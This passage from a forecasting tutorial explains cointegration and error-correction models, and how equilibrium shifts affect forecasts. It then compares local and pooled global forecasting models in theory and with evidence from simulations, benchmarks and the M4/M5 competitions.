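| $r$, between 0 and $n$ | $r$ stationary combinations and $n-r$ shared stochastic trends | Error-correction model with $r$ gaps |
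| $n$ | Every series is stationary | Levels |

To estimate the rank, the method allows for the effects of recent changes and then finds the combination of previous levels most strongly correlated with the current changes. It then repeats the search, requiring each new combination to be uncorrelated with those already found. Squaring the $n$ resulting correlations gives values between 0 and 1. The analyst tests whether all of them could be zero, then whether all but the largest could be, and continues until the test no longer rejects. These tests also need special thresholds.

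Johansen applied the method to quarterly Australian and American interest rates from 1972 to 1991 and found one cointegrating relationship. The Australian rate averaged about 3 percentage points higher. When the difference between the rates deviated from this average, the Australian rate moved to offset about 17% of that deviation in the next quarter, while the American rate did not respond significantly.

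None of this is evident from the correlation between the two rates, which was 0.60. Johansen distinguishes between the sample correlation, calculated from one history, and the population correlation, which describes how the series would vary together at a given date if history were repeated many times. In large samples the two correlations agree for stationary series, but not for independent random walks or for series with linear trends.

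The population correlation between two cointegrated series approaches +1 or −1 over time. If the starting price in port A is known, the two wheat prices have a population correlation of 0.94 after 10 weeks and 0.99 after 100. The sample correlation approaches the same limit, so it is not spurious in Johansen's sense. But it is uninformative, because every cointegrated pair has one of these two limits. The sample correlation of 0.60 for interest rates is formally an estimate of 1, which Johansen calls "hardly a useful result".

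### Does cointegration improve forecasts?

In the wheat example, the gap improves forecasts one week ahead. Many economists expected the benefit to be greatest at long horizons, because cointegration is about the long run. Engle and Yoo (1987), in *Forecasting and testing in co-integrated systems*, reached this conclusion from simulations. Christoffersen and Diebold (1996), in *Cointegration and Long-Horizon Forecasting*, argued that, by the usual measure of accuracy, the benefit is smallest at long horizons.

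Their main example is like the wheat prices, except that none of the gap carries over to the next period, so the expected gap next period is always zero. They compared joint forecasts, which use the gap, with separate forecasts, which use only each price's own past. Both methods correctly treat the prices as having stochastic trends. When every shock has variance 1, the mean squared errors for the two prices $h$ periods ahead add up to $2h+1$ with joint forecasts and about $2h+1.62$ with separate ones.

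| Periods ahead | Joint forecasts | Separate forecasts | Ratio | Ratio under the alternative measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.62 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 21 | 21.62 | 1.03 | 1.31 |
| 50 | 101 | 101.62 | 1.01 | 1.31 |

Using the gap always reduces the forecast error by 0.62, because the gap shows how much of port B's current price is temporary. But nobody can predict future movements in the shared trend, and the error from those movements grows with every period. At 50 periods ahead, the reduction is less than 1% of the total error.

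Christoffersen and Diebold's alternative measure adds the squared error in forecasting the gap to the squared error in forecasting the one-period change in port A's price. Neither error grows as the forecast looks further ahead, so the joint forecasts keep their advantage. The gap between the separate forecasts also stays bounded, because the prices stay together, but their error in forecasting the price gap has a variance of 1.62, compared with 1 for the joint forecasts. The right measure depends on how the forecast will be used. For a forecast of next year's price, cointegration gives almost no benefit to a baker who buys wheat only in port B, but it helps a merchant who profits from the price difference between the ports a great deal. However, a measure that includes the error in forecasting the gap will favour a model built around the gap.

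The choice of measure therefore decides whether cointegration appears to help at long horizons, but Engle and Yoo's result has another cause too. They compared the error-correction model with a vector autoregression in levels, which imposed neither cointegration nor unit roots. In samples of ordinary length, such a model usually underestimates how much of each value in a random walk carries over to the next. Its forecasts therefore return towards a fixed average that the series does not have, and they get worse at longer horizons.

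Christoffersen and Diebold ran 4,000 simulations with 100 observations each to separate the effect of imposing unit roots from that of imposing cointegration. The autoregression in levels did badly at long horizons, as in Engle and Yoo's study. But an autoregression in changes, which imposes unit roots and ignores cointegration, did as well at long horizons as the error-correction model by the usual measure. This is good evidence that the long-horizon gain came from the unit roots. They also cite an extensive study of real data by Hoffman and Rasche (1996), in which imposing cointegration did little for long-horizon accuracy. A forecaster who is unsure whether series are cointegrated therefore risks little at long horizons by working in changes, unless the goal is to forecast the gap between the series.

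### When the equilibrium moves

These calculations all assume that the equilibrium stays the same. Hendry and Clements (2001), in *Economic Forecasting*, argue that it often changes and that a shift in the equilibrium mean is a major cause of forecast failure. After such a shift, an error-correction model treats the new average gap between the series as a temporary disturbance and keeps forecasting a return to the old one.

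Suppose ports A and B normally have the same price, until port B introduces a harbour tax that raises its normal price to 10 above port A's. Port A's price stays at 100, port B's price closes half of the remaining gap to 110 each week, and there are no other shocks. The table compares one-week-ahead forecasts.

| Week | Actual price in port B | Error-correction forecast | Last-value forecast | Corrected forecast |
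|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 107.5 | 102.5 | 105.0 | 107.5 |
| 3 | 108.8 | 103.8 | 107.5 | 108.8 |
| 4 | 109.4 | 104.4 | 108.8 | 109.4 |

The error-correction forecast is 5 too low every week. From the second week on, it predicts a fall while the price is rising. Even after the price settles at 110, the model still forecasts 105 for the following week and close to 100 for distant weeks. The last-value forecast is also 5 too low in the first week, before anyone has seen the effect of the tax, but its error then halves each week. Hendry prefers the name "equilibrium correction" because the model corrects departures from the equilibrium it contains but cannot correct a mistake about where that equilibrium is.

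Including ordinary weekly shocks, the error-correction forecast has a mean squared error of 2.00 before the tax. A shift of size $s$ in the equilibrium raises this to $2+0.25s^2$, compared with 2.33 for the last-value forecast once prices have settled. The error-correction forecast is therefore worse if the equilibrium moves by more than 1.15, one standard deviation of the gap. After the shift of 10, its mean squared error is 27.

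Some other changes harm forecasts much less. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, shows that a change in the speed of adjustment causes errors proportional to the current gap, so they average about zero. Shifts can also cancel between series, which Hendry calls co-breaking. If a drought raises the price of wheat by 30 in both ports, the gap between the prices stays the same and its equilibrium is still correct.

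### Correcting the forecasts

Supporters of error-correction models reply that forecasters can keep the long-run relationship and still adapt to shifts by using an intercept correction, which adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. In the table, the uncorrected model was 5 too low in week 1, so the corrected forecast for week 2 adds 5 and is exactly right.

A robust version of the model gets the same result by differencing the whole error-correction equation. Its forecast of the next change is the last change plus $\alpha$ times the latest change in the gap. In week 1, both port B's price and the gap rose by 5, so the forecast change for week 2 is $5-0.5\times5=2.5$. The equilibrium mean drops out, so a past shift in it no longer matters.

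In real data, the latest error also contains that week's random shock. If the equilibrium has not moved, carrying that error forward doubles the mean squared error, from 2.00 to 4.00 in the wheat example. Averaging the last four errors would reduce this to 2.50, but the correction would take four weeks to fully reflect a shift. Hendry and Clements therefore consider making a correction only when a test detects a shift, but a forecaster who repeats an ordinary test every week will eventually get a false alarm. No correction can help with a shift that happens after the forecast.

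Hendry and Clements cite a 1999 study by Eitrheim, Husebø and Nymoen, who compared the error-correction model used by Norway's central bank with simple extrapolations. The extrapolations were more accurate up to four quarters ahead, even though they fitted past data badly, while the bank's model was more accurate at 12 quarters. The extrapolations were less biased, but their errors varied more, and at 12 quarters the extra variation outweighed the smaller bias. Christoffersen and Diebold's calculations would suggest the reverse order for cointegration alone. However, the bank's model contained much more than cointegrating relationships, so the comparison cannot isolate their effect.

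## One model per series or one model for all: the theory

Error-correction models use the level of one series to forecast another. Global models instead share parameters across series. How much that helps depends on how long each series is, how much the true parameters differ between series, and whether the same shocks affect them all.

### The case for local models

Suppose a forecaster fits an autoregression with one past value in two ways. The local fit chooses the coefficient that minimises past errors for umbrellas. The global fit minimises past errors across all products, so its past errors for umbrellas cannot be smaller and are usually larger. Both fits choose from the same set of functions, so the same allowance for overfitting applies to each. Montero-Manso and Hyndman conclude that for one series in isolation, the local method has the better worst-case guarantee. Without further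 assumptions, the other series could be arbitrarily different from umbrella sales. If the shop's other 99 products sold well and badly in alternate weeks, the pooled coefficient would be negative, and the global fit would predict a bad week for umbrellas after every good one.

More data does not remove this bias. As the weeks accumulate, the local estimate approaches the true coefficient for umbrellas, while the pooled estimate approaches an average that is wrong for almost every product. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Forecasting with panel data*, prove that with long enough series, local forecasts are on average at least as accurate as pooled ones, however many series there are. (Panel data is the econometricians' term for records of many units, such as shops or cities, over the same dates.)

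### The case for global models

Most series are short, so errors in the estimated coefficients can make forecasts noticeably worse. As a rule of thumb, estimating $k$ coefficients from $T$ observations increases the mean squared error of a one-step forecast by about $k/T$ times the variance of the shocks. With ten coefficients, the increase is about 20% of that variance for 50 weeks of data on one product, but only 0.2% for 50 weeks on each of 100 products that share the coefficients and have independent shocks.

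Forecasters with short series usually use very simple local models or build in what they already know, such as the length of the season. Pooling lets them estimate richer patterns from the data instead. A few years of monthly sales contain only a few Decembers for each product, but hundreds across all the products in a shop.

### Where the two break even

Suppose the carry-over coefficient $\phi$ averages 0.6 across a large number of products and varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.1. A local estimate from $T$ weeks has a variance of about

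$$\frac{1-\phi^2}{T} = \frac{0.64}{T}$$

With enough products, the pooled estimate has almost no sampling error, but it gives every product a coefficient of 0.6. Its mean squared error is therefore the variance of the true coefficients, $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The local estimate's mean squared error, $0.64/T$, equals this when $T = 64$. The pooled coefficient is therefore more accurate on average until a product has about 15 months of weekly data.

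The break-even point falls sharply as the products differ more. It would be 256 weeks if the standard deviation of the coefficients were 0.05, but only 16 weeks if the standard deviation were 0.2.

Pesaran and colleagues derive the same trade-off for linear models with any number of predictors. When there are many series, the average squared errors are approximately

$$\text{local: } \bar\sigma^2 + \frac{h}{T} \qquad\qquad \text{pooled: } \bar\sigma^2 + \Delta$$

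where $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the shocks, $h$ measures the cost of estimating the coefficients and $\Delta$ the cost of ignoring the differences between them. Only the local cost shrinks as $T$ grows. In one of their examples, the carry-over coefficients are spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.8, and $\Delta$ is 11.7% of the variance of the shocks. A local estimate would cost less than that with only about nine observations. When the range is almost exactly 0 to 1, $\Delta$ rises to 32.8%, because the most persistent series also vary the most, which magnifies any error in their coefficients.

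The variance that estimation error adds to a local model's forecasts also depends on the current value of the predictor. For a model with a constant and one predictor that past shocks don't affect, it is about $(1+z^2)/T$ of the variance of the shocks, where $z$ is the predictor's distance from its average in standard deviations. With 20 observations, that is 5% at the average, 10% one standard deviation away and 25% two standard deviations away. A local model is therefore least reliable when the predictor is far from its average. Pooling helps most in those conditions if the series have similar slopes, but it can also do the most harm there if they don't, because the error in the pooled slope is multiplied by the same distance.

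### Partial pooling

A forecaster does not have to choose one extreme. Partial pooling estimates each coefficient as a weighted average of the local estimate $\hat\phi_i$ and the group average $\bar\phi$:

$$\tilde\phi_i = w\,\hat\phi_i + (1-w)\,\bar\phi, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true coefficients across products and $v$ is the variance of the local estimate. With $\tau^2 = 0.01$ and $v = 0.64/T$, the weight on the product's own estimate is $T/(T+64)$. The table shows how much each method adds to the mean squared error, as a percentage of the shock variance.

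| Weeks of data | Weight on own estimate | Local | Fully pooled | Partially pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The local method adds $1/T$ and partial pooling adds $1/(T+64)$, so in this example the rest of the group is worth 64 extra weeks of a product's own data. If a product's local estimate is 0.9, partial pooling changes it to 0.67 with 20 weeks of data and 0.83 with 200. With only 20 weeks, an estimate that high is more likely to be due to chance than to an unusual product.

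Sometimes, though, the product really is unusual. If its true coefficient is 0.8, partial pooling with a weight of 0.24 and 20 weeks of data adds about 7% to its error, compared with 5% for a local model and 11% for full pooling. Partial pooling is the most accurate on average, but not for every product.

In practice, the forecaster also has to estimate $\tau^2$. With 20 weeks of data, local estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.2, twice that of the true coefficients, because they include sampling error with a variance of 0.032. Empirical Bayes methods estimate the weights from the data. Pesaran and colleagues use a version that takes the variance of the local estimates as $\tau^2$, without subtracting the sampling variance. In the example above, this would raise the weight on a product's own estimate from 0.24 to 0.57, and the added error from 1.2% to 1.9%. With a single coefficient,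 this version never gives a product's own estimate less than half the weight. It loses some of the gain from pooling but protects unusual products better, which may help explain why it beat local models for more than 90% of the American house-price and consumer-price series in their tests.

### One function for every series

These calculations assume that the global model gives every series the same coefficient. A more flexible function could treat series differently according to their histories. Montero-Manso and Hyndman state in their Proposition 1 that for any finite set of series and any local method, a single global function exists that produces exactly the same forecasts.

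The proof treats the function as a lookup table. The function takes a series' whole history as its input, so the table can list each history next to its local forecast. If two series have identical histories, a local method gives them the same forecast because the history is its only input, so each history in the table has only one forecast.

This is not true of regression in general. Suppose a shop predicts sales of ice cream and umbrellas from the temperature alone. On a 25-degree day the two products need different forecasts, but a single function of temperature can give only one. Adding each product's past sales as an input solves the problem, because the function can then give each product a different forecast.

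Proposition 1 proves that, contrary to common belief, a single function can forecast dissimilar series. But Godahewa, Bandara and colleagues (2020), in *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that the proof gives no way to construct that function. Writing down the lookup table would require having all the local forecasts first, and the table would reproduce their mistakes. The proposition also doesn't imply that fitting a global model to past data will find such a function, or that the function will work on next year's data.

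It also requires the whole history. Suppose umbrellas and gloves both normally sell 100 a week, and both sold 100 and then 110 in the last two weeks. If 60% of a deviation carries over to the next week for umbrellas and none does for gloves, the right forecasts are 106 and 100. A global function of the last two values has to give the same forecast for both. A function of the last 50 values could detect from the earlier data that umbrella sales are more persistent. A linear function could not do this fully, because it cannot multiply the persistence estimated from the history by the latest deviation. A neural network could in principle, which would be close to partial pooling.

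### Complexity and the number of series

Proposition 2 is about overfitting. It limits how much larger a method's future error can be than its past error, when errors are on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose there are $K$ independent series, each with the equivalent of $N$ independent observations. ($N$ is smaller than the length of the series if its values are autocorrelated.) Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

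$$E_{\text{future}} < E_{\text{past}} + \sqrt{\frac{C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2NK}}$$

where $C$ measures complexity. For a global method, $C$ is the logarithm of the number of functions it can choose from. For local methods, it is the sum of these logarithms over all the series. If each local method chooses from three functions, for example, there are $3^K$ possible combinations for the whole set, and with more combinations it is easier to find one that fits the past by luck.

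For local methods, $C$ grows in proportion to $K$ and cancels the $K$ in the denominator, so adding series does not lower the limit. For a global method, $C$ stays the same and the limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. The table shows the maximum gap between past and future error when $N = 50$, $\delta = 0.05$, and each model has one coefficient, stored as one of $2^{64}$ possible numbers.

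| Number of series | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

A gap of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1 is a very weak guarantee. The result covers the worst case and greatly overstates the error that estimating one coefficient usually adds. Montero-Manso and Hyndman use it only to compare methods, and they acknowledge that a better bound does not guarantee a better forecast. The table also leaves out the local method's usual advantage of lower past error.

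The result requires independent errors, but the series can come from completely different processes. If they are too different for the global model, its past error will be high, and the forecaster will see that before relying on it. Overfitting by a local model is harder to notice because its past error is low.

### Longer memory and smaller groups

The two limits are equal when $C$ is equal, so a global model can be as complex as all the local models combined and still have as good a guarantee. For autoregressions, Montero-Manso and Hyndman express this complexity as the number of past values a model uses. If 100 local models each use two past values, a global model can use 200. It may also need more than two, since a longer history helps it distinguish between series. These results contradict the older practice of giving the pooled model the same form as the local ones.

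The series still have to be long enough to supply those past values. Another way to use the extra complexity is to choose more flexible functions, such as polynomials or neural networks.

A third option is to partition the series into groups and fit one model to each group. Global and local models are the extreme cases, with one group containing every series and $K$ groups of one series each. In the table's example, splitting 100 series into ten groups would give a maximum gap of 0.21, compared with 0.07 for one model and 0.67 for 100 models. Even random groups can improve forecasts if a single model is too simple for the whole collection, as Montero-Manso and Hyndman found with linear models.

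Grouping similar series should work better, but choosing the groups after looking at the data adds another way to overfit, which this calculation doesn't include. A series can also end up in the wrong group. Godahewa and colleagues reduce that risk by clustering the series several times, with different numbers of groups or different starting points, and averaging the resulting forecasts.

### The effective number of series

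The strongest assumption in Proposition 2 is that the series are independent. Shops in one country share recessions, holidays and bad weather. Suppose that on any date the forecast errors of $K$ series all have variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair has a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\left[1+(K-1)\rho\right]$$

With independent errors it would be $\sigma^2/K$. The $K$ series are therefore worth only

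$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 series and a correlation of 0.3, that is $100/30.7$, or about three. A thousand series would also be worth about three, because $K_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$.

In this formula, $\rho$ is the correlation between forecast errors, the part of each series that the model did not predict. It can be very different from the correlation between levels. In the earlier example, the levels of umbrella and birdseed sales had a correlation of 0.89, but once the model includes their trends, the errors are uncorrelated and both series count in full. Conversely, two random walks with closely related steps can have levels that show little correlation over a particular sample.

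The formula applies directly to a constant that all the series share, such as an average growth rate. The loss is smaller for a carry-over coefficient, because the relevant correlation is between the products of each error and the previous value. This correlation is $\rho^2$ if all the series have the same carry-over, so one hundred series with $\rho = 0.3$ are equivalent to about ten independent series. In the storm example, the shocks to umbrella and battery sales had a correlation of 0.9, so the two series are equivalent to only 1.1 independent series. Pooling them would reduce the added error from 5% to about 4.5%, compared with 2.5% if the shocks were independent.

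Econometricians have reached similar conclusions for several kinds of model. Phillips and Sul (2003), in *Dynamic panel estimation and homogeneity testing under cross section dependence*, found that pooled least squares gives "little gain in precision" over a single series if the analyst ignores correlation between the errors. Phillips and Sul (2007) found that shared shocks can leave the estimates highly variable even when the number of series is very large. *Panel Quantile Regression with Common Shocks* (2026) examines models of quantiles, such as the level that sales will exceed in one week out of ten. With independent series, the typical error in the coefficients shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{KT}$, so four times as many series would halve it. When common shocks affect every series, it shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so beyond some point only more dates reduce it.

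Suppose an analyst pools five years of monthly price changes for 500 shares during a long boom. The average change is 1% a month, the standard deviation of each share's changes is 8%, and the correlation between shares is 0.3. If the analyst treats all 30,000 changes as independent, the standard error of the average is 0.05 percentage points, and the upward trend appears to be about 22 standard errors from zero. The correct standard error, which accounts for the correlation, is 0.57 percentage points, so the trend is only 1.8 standard errors from zero. All 500 series cover what is in effect the same history, and a model fitted to them may well forecast that shares usually rise by 1% a month.

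*A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) surveys methods for regressions whose errors are correlated within groups, such as all the shares in one month. These corrections show the uncertainty but do not reduce it. Phillips and Sul do gain precision by estimating the correlation between the errors and using it in the fit. A forecaster can also subtract the average of all the series at each date, pool what remains and forecast the average separately, though the average is still one series with one history.

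Both theoretical arguments for pooling have this limit. Pesaran and colleagues state that pooled and partially pooled forecasts are optimal only if the series are independent or weakly related, and that strong shared factors belong in the model. Montero-Manso and Hyndman write that global models lose their guarantees under heavy dependence, although forecasters can still try them.

Shared shocks don't make local models any better, though, because a model fitted to one share is fitted to the same boom. In the worst case, the gap for a global model is as large as the table's value for one series, 0.69. This limit holds however closely the series are related, because averaging the errors across series leaves one number between 0 and 1 for each date. The global model then has the same overfitting risk as a model fitted to a single series, and it still has to fit all the series with one function.

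### Rescaling and differencing before pooling

With one predictor and no constant, the pooled least-squares coefficient is an average of the local coefficients, each weighted by the sum of its series' squared past values. Suppose weekly sales of 99 products vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 10 and a carry-over of 0.6, while one bestseller has a standard deviation of 1,000 and no carry-over. After subtracting the averages, the bestseller gets about 99% of the weight, and the pooled coefficient is about 0.006. If the forecaster first divides each series by its standard deviation, the pooled coefficient is 0.594.

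Forecasters use several scales for this, including a series' average, its standard deviation and its average absolute change. Montero-Manso and Hyndman use the scale from the MASE formula, so minimising absolute errors in the rescaled data also minimises the MASE. The forecaster should calculate the scale from training data only, then multiply the forecasts by it.

Rescaling also corrects for differences in persistence. Even if every product's shocks have the same variance, more persistent products vary more and so get more weight without rescaling. In the break-even example, that extra weight would make the pooled coefficient about 0.62 instead of 0.60.

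But rescaling removes information about size. The share of time that a motorway lane is occupied, for example, cannot exceed 1. A lane close to that limit can only become less busy, but after rescaling it may look the same as a half-empty one. Montero-Manso and Hyndman therefore suggest giving the model each series' scale as an extra input.

Differences in average level cause another problem. Suppose each product's sales vary around its own average with a variance of 25 and a carry-over of 0.6, and the averages themselves have a variance of 100 across products. A pooled regression with one constant would estimate the carry-over as

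$$\frac{100 + 0.6\times 25}{100+25} = 0.92$$

A product that sells more than the others this week will probably do so next week too, and the regression treats this permanent difference as persistence.

Subtracting each series' own average solves this problem, but it biases the estimated carry-over downwards in short samples. The average includes later values, so subtracting it creates a negative correlation between the predictor and the error. Pooling makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. In Phillips and Sul's simulations with a true carry-over of 0.9 and 50 observations per series, the median estimate was 0.83 for one series and 0.85 for 30 pooled series, and 95% of the pooled estimates were below 0.875. Subtracting a separate trend line from each of the 30 series lowered the median to 0.80. With 200 observations, the median after subtracting averages was 0.89. The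 bias has little effect on forecasts one step ahead, but it makes shocks appear to fade too quickly. The pooled median of 0.85 implies that half of a shock disappears in 4.3 periods, when the true figure is 6.6.

If the series have stochastic trends, the forecaster should usually difference them before pooling. The model then forecasts the next change, which the forecaster adds to the last level. For series that grow in percentage terms, changes in logarithms also remove most differences in scale. Pooling levels is especially risky when the series share a stochastic trend that the model leaves out. *Panel Cointegration with Global Stochastic Trends* (2008) shows that pooled least squares in levels is then generally inconsistent, meaning the estimate need not approach the true coefficient even with unlimited data. If the shared influence is stationary, the estimate can still approach the true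 value.

Differencing does not make the series independent. In the share-price example, the data were already price changes, and the 500 shares still provided only about as much information as three independent series.

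## Whether pooled models beat single-series baselines: the evidence

In theory, pooling should help most when series are short, numerous and alike. Simulations provide the clearest test of this, because the researcher knows how each series was generated and can change one condition at a time. Studies of real data are closer to practice, but most change the type of model as well as the pooling, so it is harder to tell how much of the difference in accuracy comes from pooling.

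### Simulated series

Hewamalage and colleagues generated series from five processes:

- a linear autoregression, in which each value depends on the previous three values and a new shock;
- a seasonal autoregression, in which each month depends on the same month a year earlier;
- the chaotic logistic map, a model of animal populations in which growth slows and reverses as numbers rise;
- a threshold autoregression, which switches between linear rules when a past value crosses a limit;
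- the Mackey–Glass equation, a model of white blood cell counts in some leukaemia patients.

The first two processes are linear and the other three are not. For each process, the researchers compared local autoregressions with four kinds of global model. Pooled regression was the simplest and the only linear one. The others were a feed-forward neural network, a recurrent network (which reads a series in order and keeps a running summary of it) and boosted trees (which add up the predictions of many small decision trees). The researchers repeated each experiment on 100 or 1,000 simulated datasets and averaged the errors.

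One experiment cut a single long series into 100 short ones, keeping the total amount of data the same. A local model with the correct three past values had an sMAPE of 17.5 when it could use all 1,800 values of the linear autoregression in one piece. When it could use only the last piece of 18 values, its error rose to 19.5. Pooled regression on all 100 pieces brought the error back down to 17.7. A local model with ten past values had an error of 32.9 on the short piece because it had to estimate too many coefficients.

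They also simulated 100 longer series from a single process and 100 longer series that each had their own coefficients. The table gives the sMAPE for the short identical series and for the mixed ones. Where there were several local or nonlinear models, it shows only the best.

| Process | Short, identical: local | Short, identical: pooled regression | Short, identical: nonlinear global | Mixed: local | Mixed: pooled regression | Mixed: nonlinear global |
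|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear autoregression | 18.8 | 17.7 | 18.1 | 19.9 | 21.7 | 20.9 |
| Seasonal autoregression | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 21.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 |
| Logistic map | 57.7 | 53.4 | 49.2 | 27.6 | 27.6 | 27.5 |
| Threshold autoregression | 22.3 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.8 |
| Mackey–Glass | 9.2 | 7.1 | 0.9 | 10.9 | 12.0 | 6.8 |

On short identical series, pooled regression beat the best local model for every process except the seasonal one, where their scores were almost equal. The local seasonal model has only one coefficient, so 24 values were enough to estimate it. On longer identical series, pooled regression lost most of its advantage. For the linear autoregression, for example, it scored 21.1 and the best local model scored 21.2.

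The local models did best on mixed series from the two linear processes. In the mixed linear autoregressions, the recurrent network's sMAPE was 4.77% worse than the best local model's, and pooled regression's was 8.98% worse. Using ten past values instead of three improved the network but not pooled regression, as the theory suggests for a linear function.

For the nonlinear processes, the type of model often mattered more than pooling. On short Mackey–Glass series, boosted trees had a tenth of the local autoregression's error, while pooled linear regression reduced that error by less than a quarter. On the mixed threshold series, the local model with exactly the right form came last, 12.7% behind boosted trees. The 240 values per series were apparently too few to estimate all its coefficients.

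The researchers also tested whether telling a global model which group each series belongs to improves its forecasts. They mixed logistic-map series with four different sets of coefficients and added a group label to the inputs. The label lowered the recurrent network's sMAPE from 38.3 to 36.7, and the feed-forward network and boosted trees improved less. Pooled regression stayed at 38.9. A label entered on its own in a linear regression can only shift a group's forecasts up or down, but these groups differed in how past values affect future ones.

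The simulated series in these experiments were independent, apart from the pieces cut from one long series. This favours pooling, because independent series have none of the shared shocks that reduce the effective number of series in a real collection. Some of the local models also had an advantage, because they used the true form of the process, which a forecaster with real data never knows.

### Benchmark collections

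Montero-Manso and Hyndman ran a deliberately simple test on public collections of real series. They fitted one linear autoregression to each whole collection, tried every possible number of past values, and compared the forecasts with those from three established local methods: exponential smoothing, which weights recent values most heavily; ARIMA, which combines differencing with autoregression and past forecast errors; and Theta.

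On 617 monthly series from the M1 competition of the 1980s, the global model became more accurate than all three local methods once it used about 25 past values as inputs. It had 25 coefficients in total, while the ARIMA models had about 1,600. Going from 12 to 13 past values cut the global model's error by almost 30%. Thirteen values are just enough for a model to take the latest value and add the change from the same time a year earlier.

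The global linear model also beat the local methods on nearly all the other collections, including tourism, electricity, road traffic and hospital data. It beat only two of the three local methods on a set of mostly artificial series from a 2016 competition and on a set of American economic indicators.

These results overstate what a forecaster could have achieved, because the comparison covers every memory length on the test data and a forecaster would have had to choose one beforehand. For some collections, the researchers also had to leave out series shorter than the model's memory. When they kept all 1,428 monthly series from the M3 competition, a neural network came close to the accuracy of the local methods, but the linear model did not.

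Pooling was least successful on the most varied collection, the 100,000 series of the M4 competition, which range from hourly to yearly data. For forecasts one step ahead, ARIMA had a MASE of 0.762 and exponential smoothing 0.764. A single linear model for all the series scored 0.928, and a single neural network scored 0.815. Fitting a separate network for each frequency lowered the error to 0.763, and giving one network the frequency and other descriptive features lowered it to 0.760, so the best global model only tied with ARIMA. All the global models could use only 12 past values, the most that the shortest series allowed, which was a serious handicap on hourly or monthly data.

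### The M4 and M5 competitions

Competitions avoid one weakness of benchmark studies, because entrants forecast without seeing the outcomes. Slawek Smyl won the M4 competition in 2018 with a hybrid model. It gave each series its own coefficients for level and seasonal pattern, and modelled the rest with a recurrent network whose weights were shared across all series. According to the organisers, its error (sMAPE) was about 9% lower than that of their main benchmark, an average of three exponential smoothing methods, and about 16% lower than that of repeating the last value, adjusted for the season.

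None of the six entries that relied on machine learning alone beat the benchmark average, and only one beat the seasonally adjusted last value. Many forecasters concluded at the time that machine learning was unsuited to this kind of data, but Montero-Manso and Hyndman cite purely global methods that did well on the same data soon afterwards. In their own tests, a quadratic autoregression with only 24 coefficients, fitted to all 23,000 yearly series, had a MASE of 3.01, which would have come second in the yearly part of the competition.

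The M5 competition, in 2020, used daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores, or 30,490 series. Boosted trees fitted across many series won and took many other top places. The winner's error was about 22% lower than that of the organisers' best benchmark, a set of exponential smoothing models. That figure is an average over 12 levels of aggregation, from total sales down to one product in one store. At the lowest level, the margin was only a few per cent. Daily sales of a single product are mostly noise that no model can predict, but much of that noise cancels out in the totals, which makes differences between the models visible.

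M5 is good evidence that global models can win in retail, but their margin over the exponential smoothing benchmark does not isolate the effect of pooling, because entrants could also use prices, promotions and holidays, which the benchmark ignored. Pooling also did not guarantee success, since fewer than one in ten of the roughly 5,500 teams beat that benchmark.

### Does grouping similar series help?

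A retailer could fit one model to everything it sells or a separate model to each department. The products in a smaller group are more alike, but there is less data to fit the model. Oliveira and Ramos (2023), in *Investigating the Accuracy of Autoregressive Recurrent Networks*, measured this trade-off on the M5 data. They used DeepAR, a recurrent network from Amazon, and divided the series by state, store, product category, department and combinations of these. They reported both MASE and the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), a similar measure that squares the errors.

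| Method | Number of models | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global model | 1 | 0.572 | 0.782 |
| By state | 3 | 0.564 | 0.781 |
| By department | 7 | 0.559 | 0.781 |
| By state and department | 21 | 0.551 | 0.781 |
| By store and department | 70 | 0.554 | 0.784 |
| Average of all the groupings' forecasts | 154 | 0.558 | 0.776 |
| Local ARIMA | 30,490 | 0.798 | 0.934 |
| Local exponential smoothing | 30,490 | 0.808 | 0.929 |
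| Same day last week | None | 0.905 | 1.238 |

Grouping helped slightly up to a point. MASE was 3.6% lower with 21 groups than with a single model, but it began to rise again with 70 groups, some containing only 149 series. No grouping lowered RMSSE by even 1%, and 70 groups did slightly worse than the single model. Averaging the forecasts from all the groupings gave the lowest RMSSE, but that gain was also under 1%.

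The difference between global and local models was far larger. The single global model's MASE was 28% lower than that of ARIMA, and its RMSSE was 16% lower than that of exponential smoothing. Not all of this came from pooling, because a neural network also differs from ARIMA in many ways, and the study had no local neural networks for comparison. The exponential smoothing models also used logarithms of sales, an awkward choice for products that sell nothing on many days. The choice of measure matters too, because MASE uses absolute errors, which are smallest for forecasts near the median, and the median is zero for a product that sells on fewer than half of all days. RMSSE uses squared errors, which are smallest for forecasts near the mean.

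The small gain from grouping may not be due to similarity, because Montero-Manso and Hyndman also improved forecasts of the M4 monthly series by grouping the series at random. Oliveira and Ramos did not test random groups. They suggest that smaller groups helped DeepAR capture dependencies between products, but the model forecasts each product from its own past sales, so other products can help only through the shared parameters.

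Another approach is to group series by which global model forecasts them best. López-Oriona, Montero-Manso and Vilar (2023), in *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models*, start with random groups and fit a global model to each. They move every series to the group whose model forecasts it best on a later validation period, refit the models, and repeat until the groups stop changing. In most of their simulations, the method recovered the true groups better than the alternatives, and it generally forecast better than local models or a single global one.

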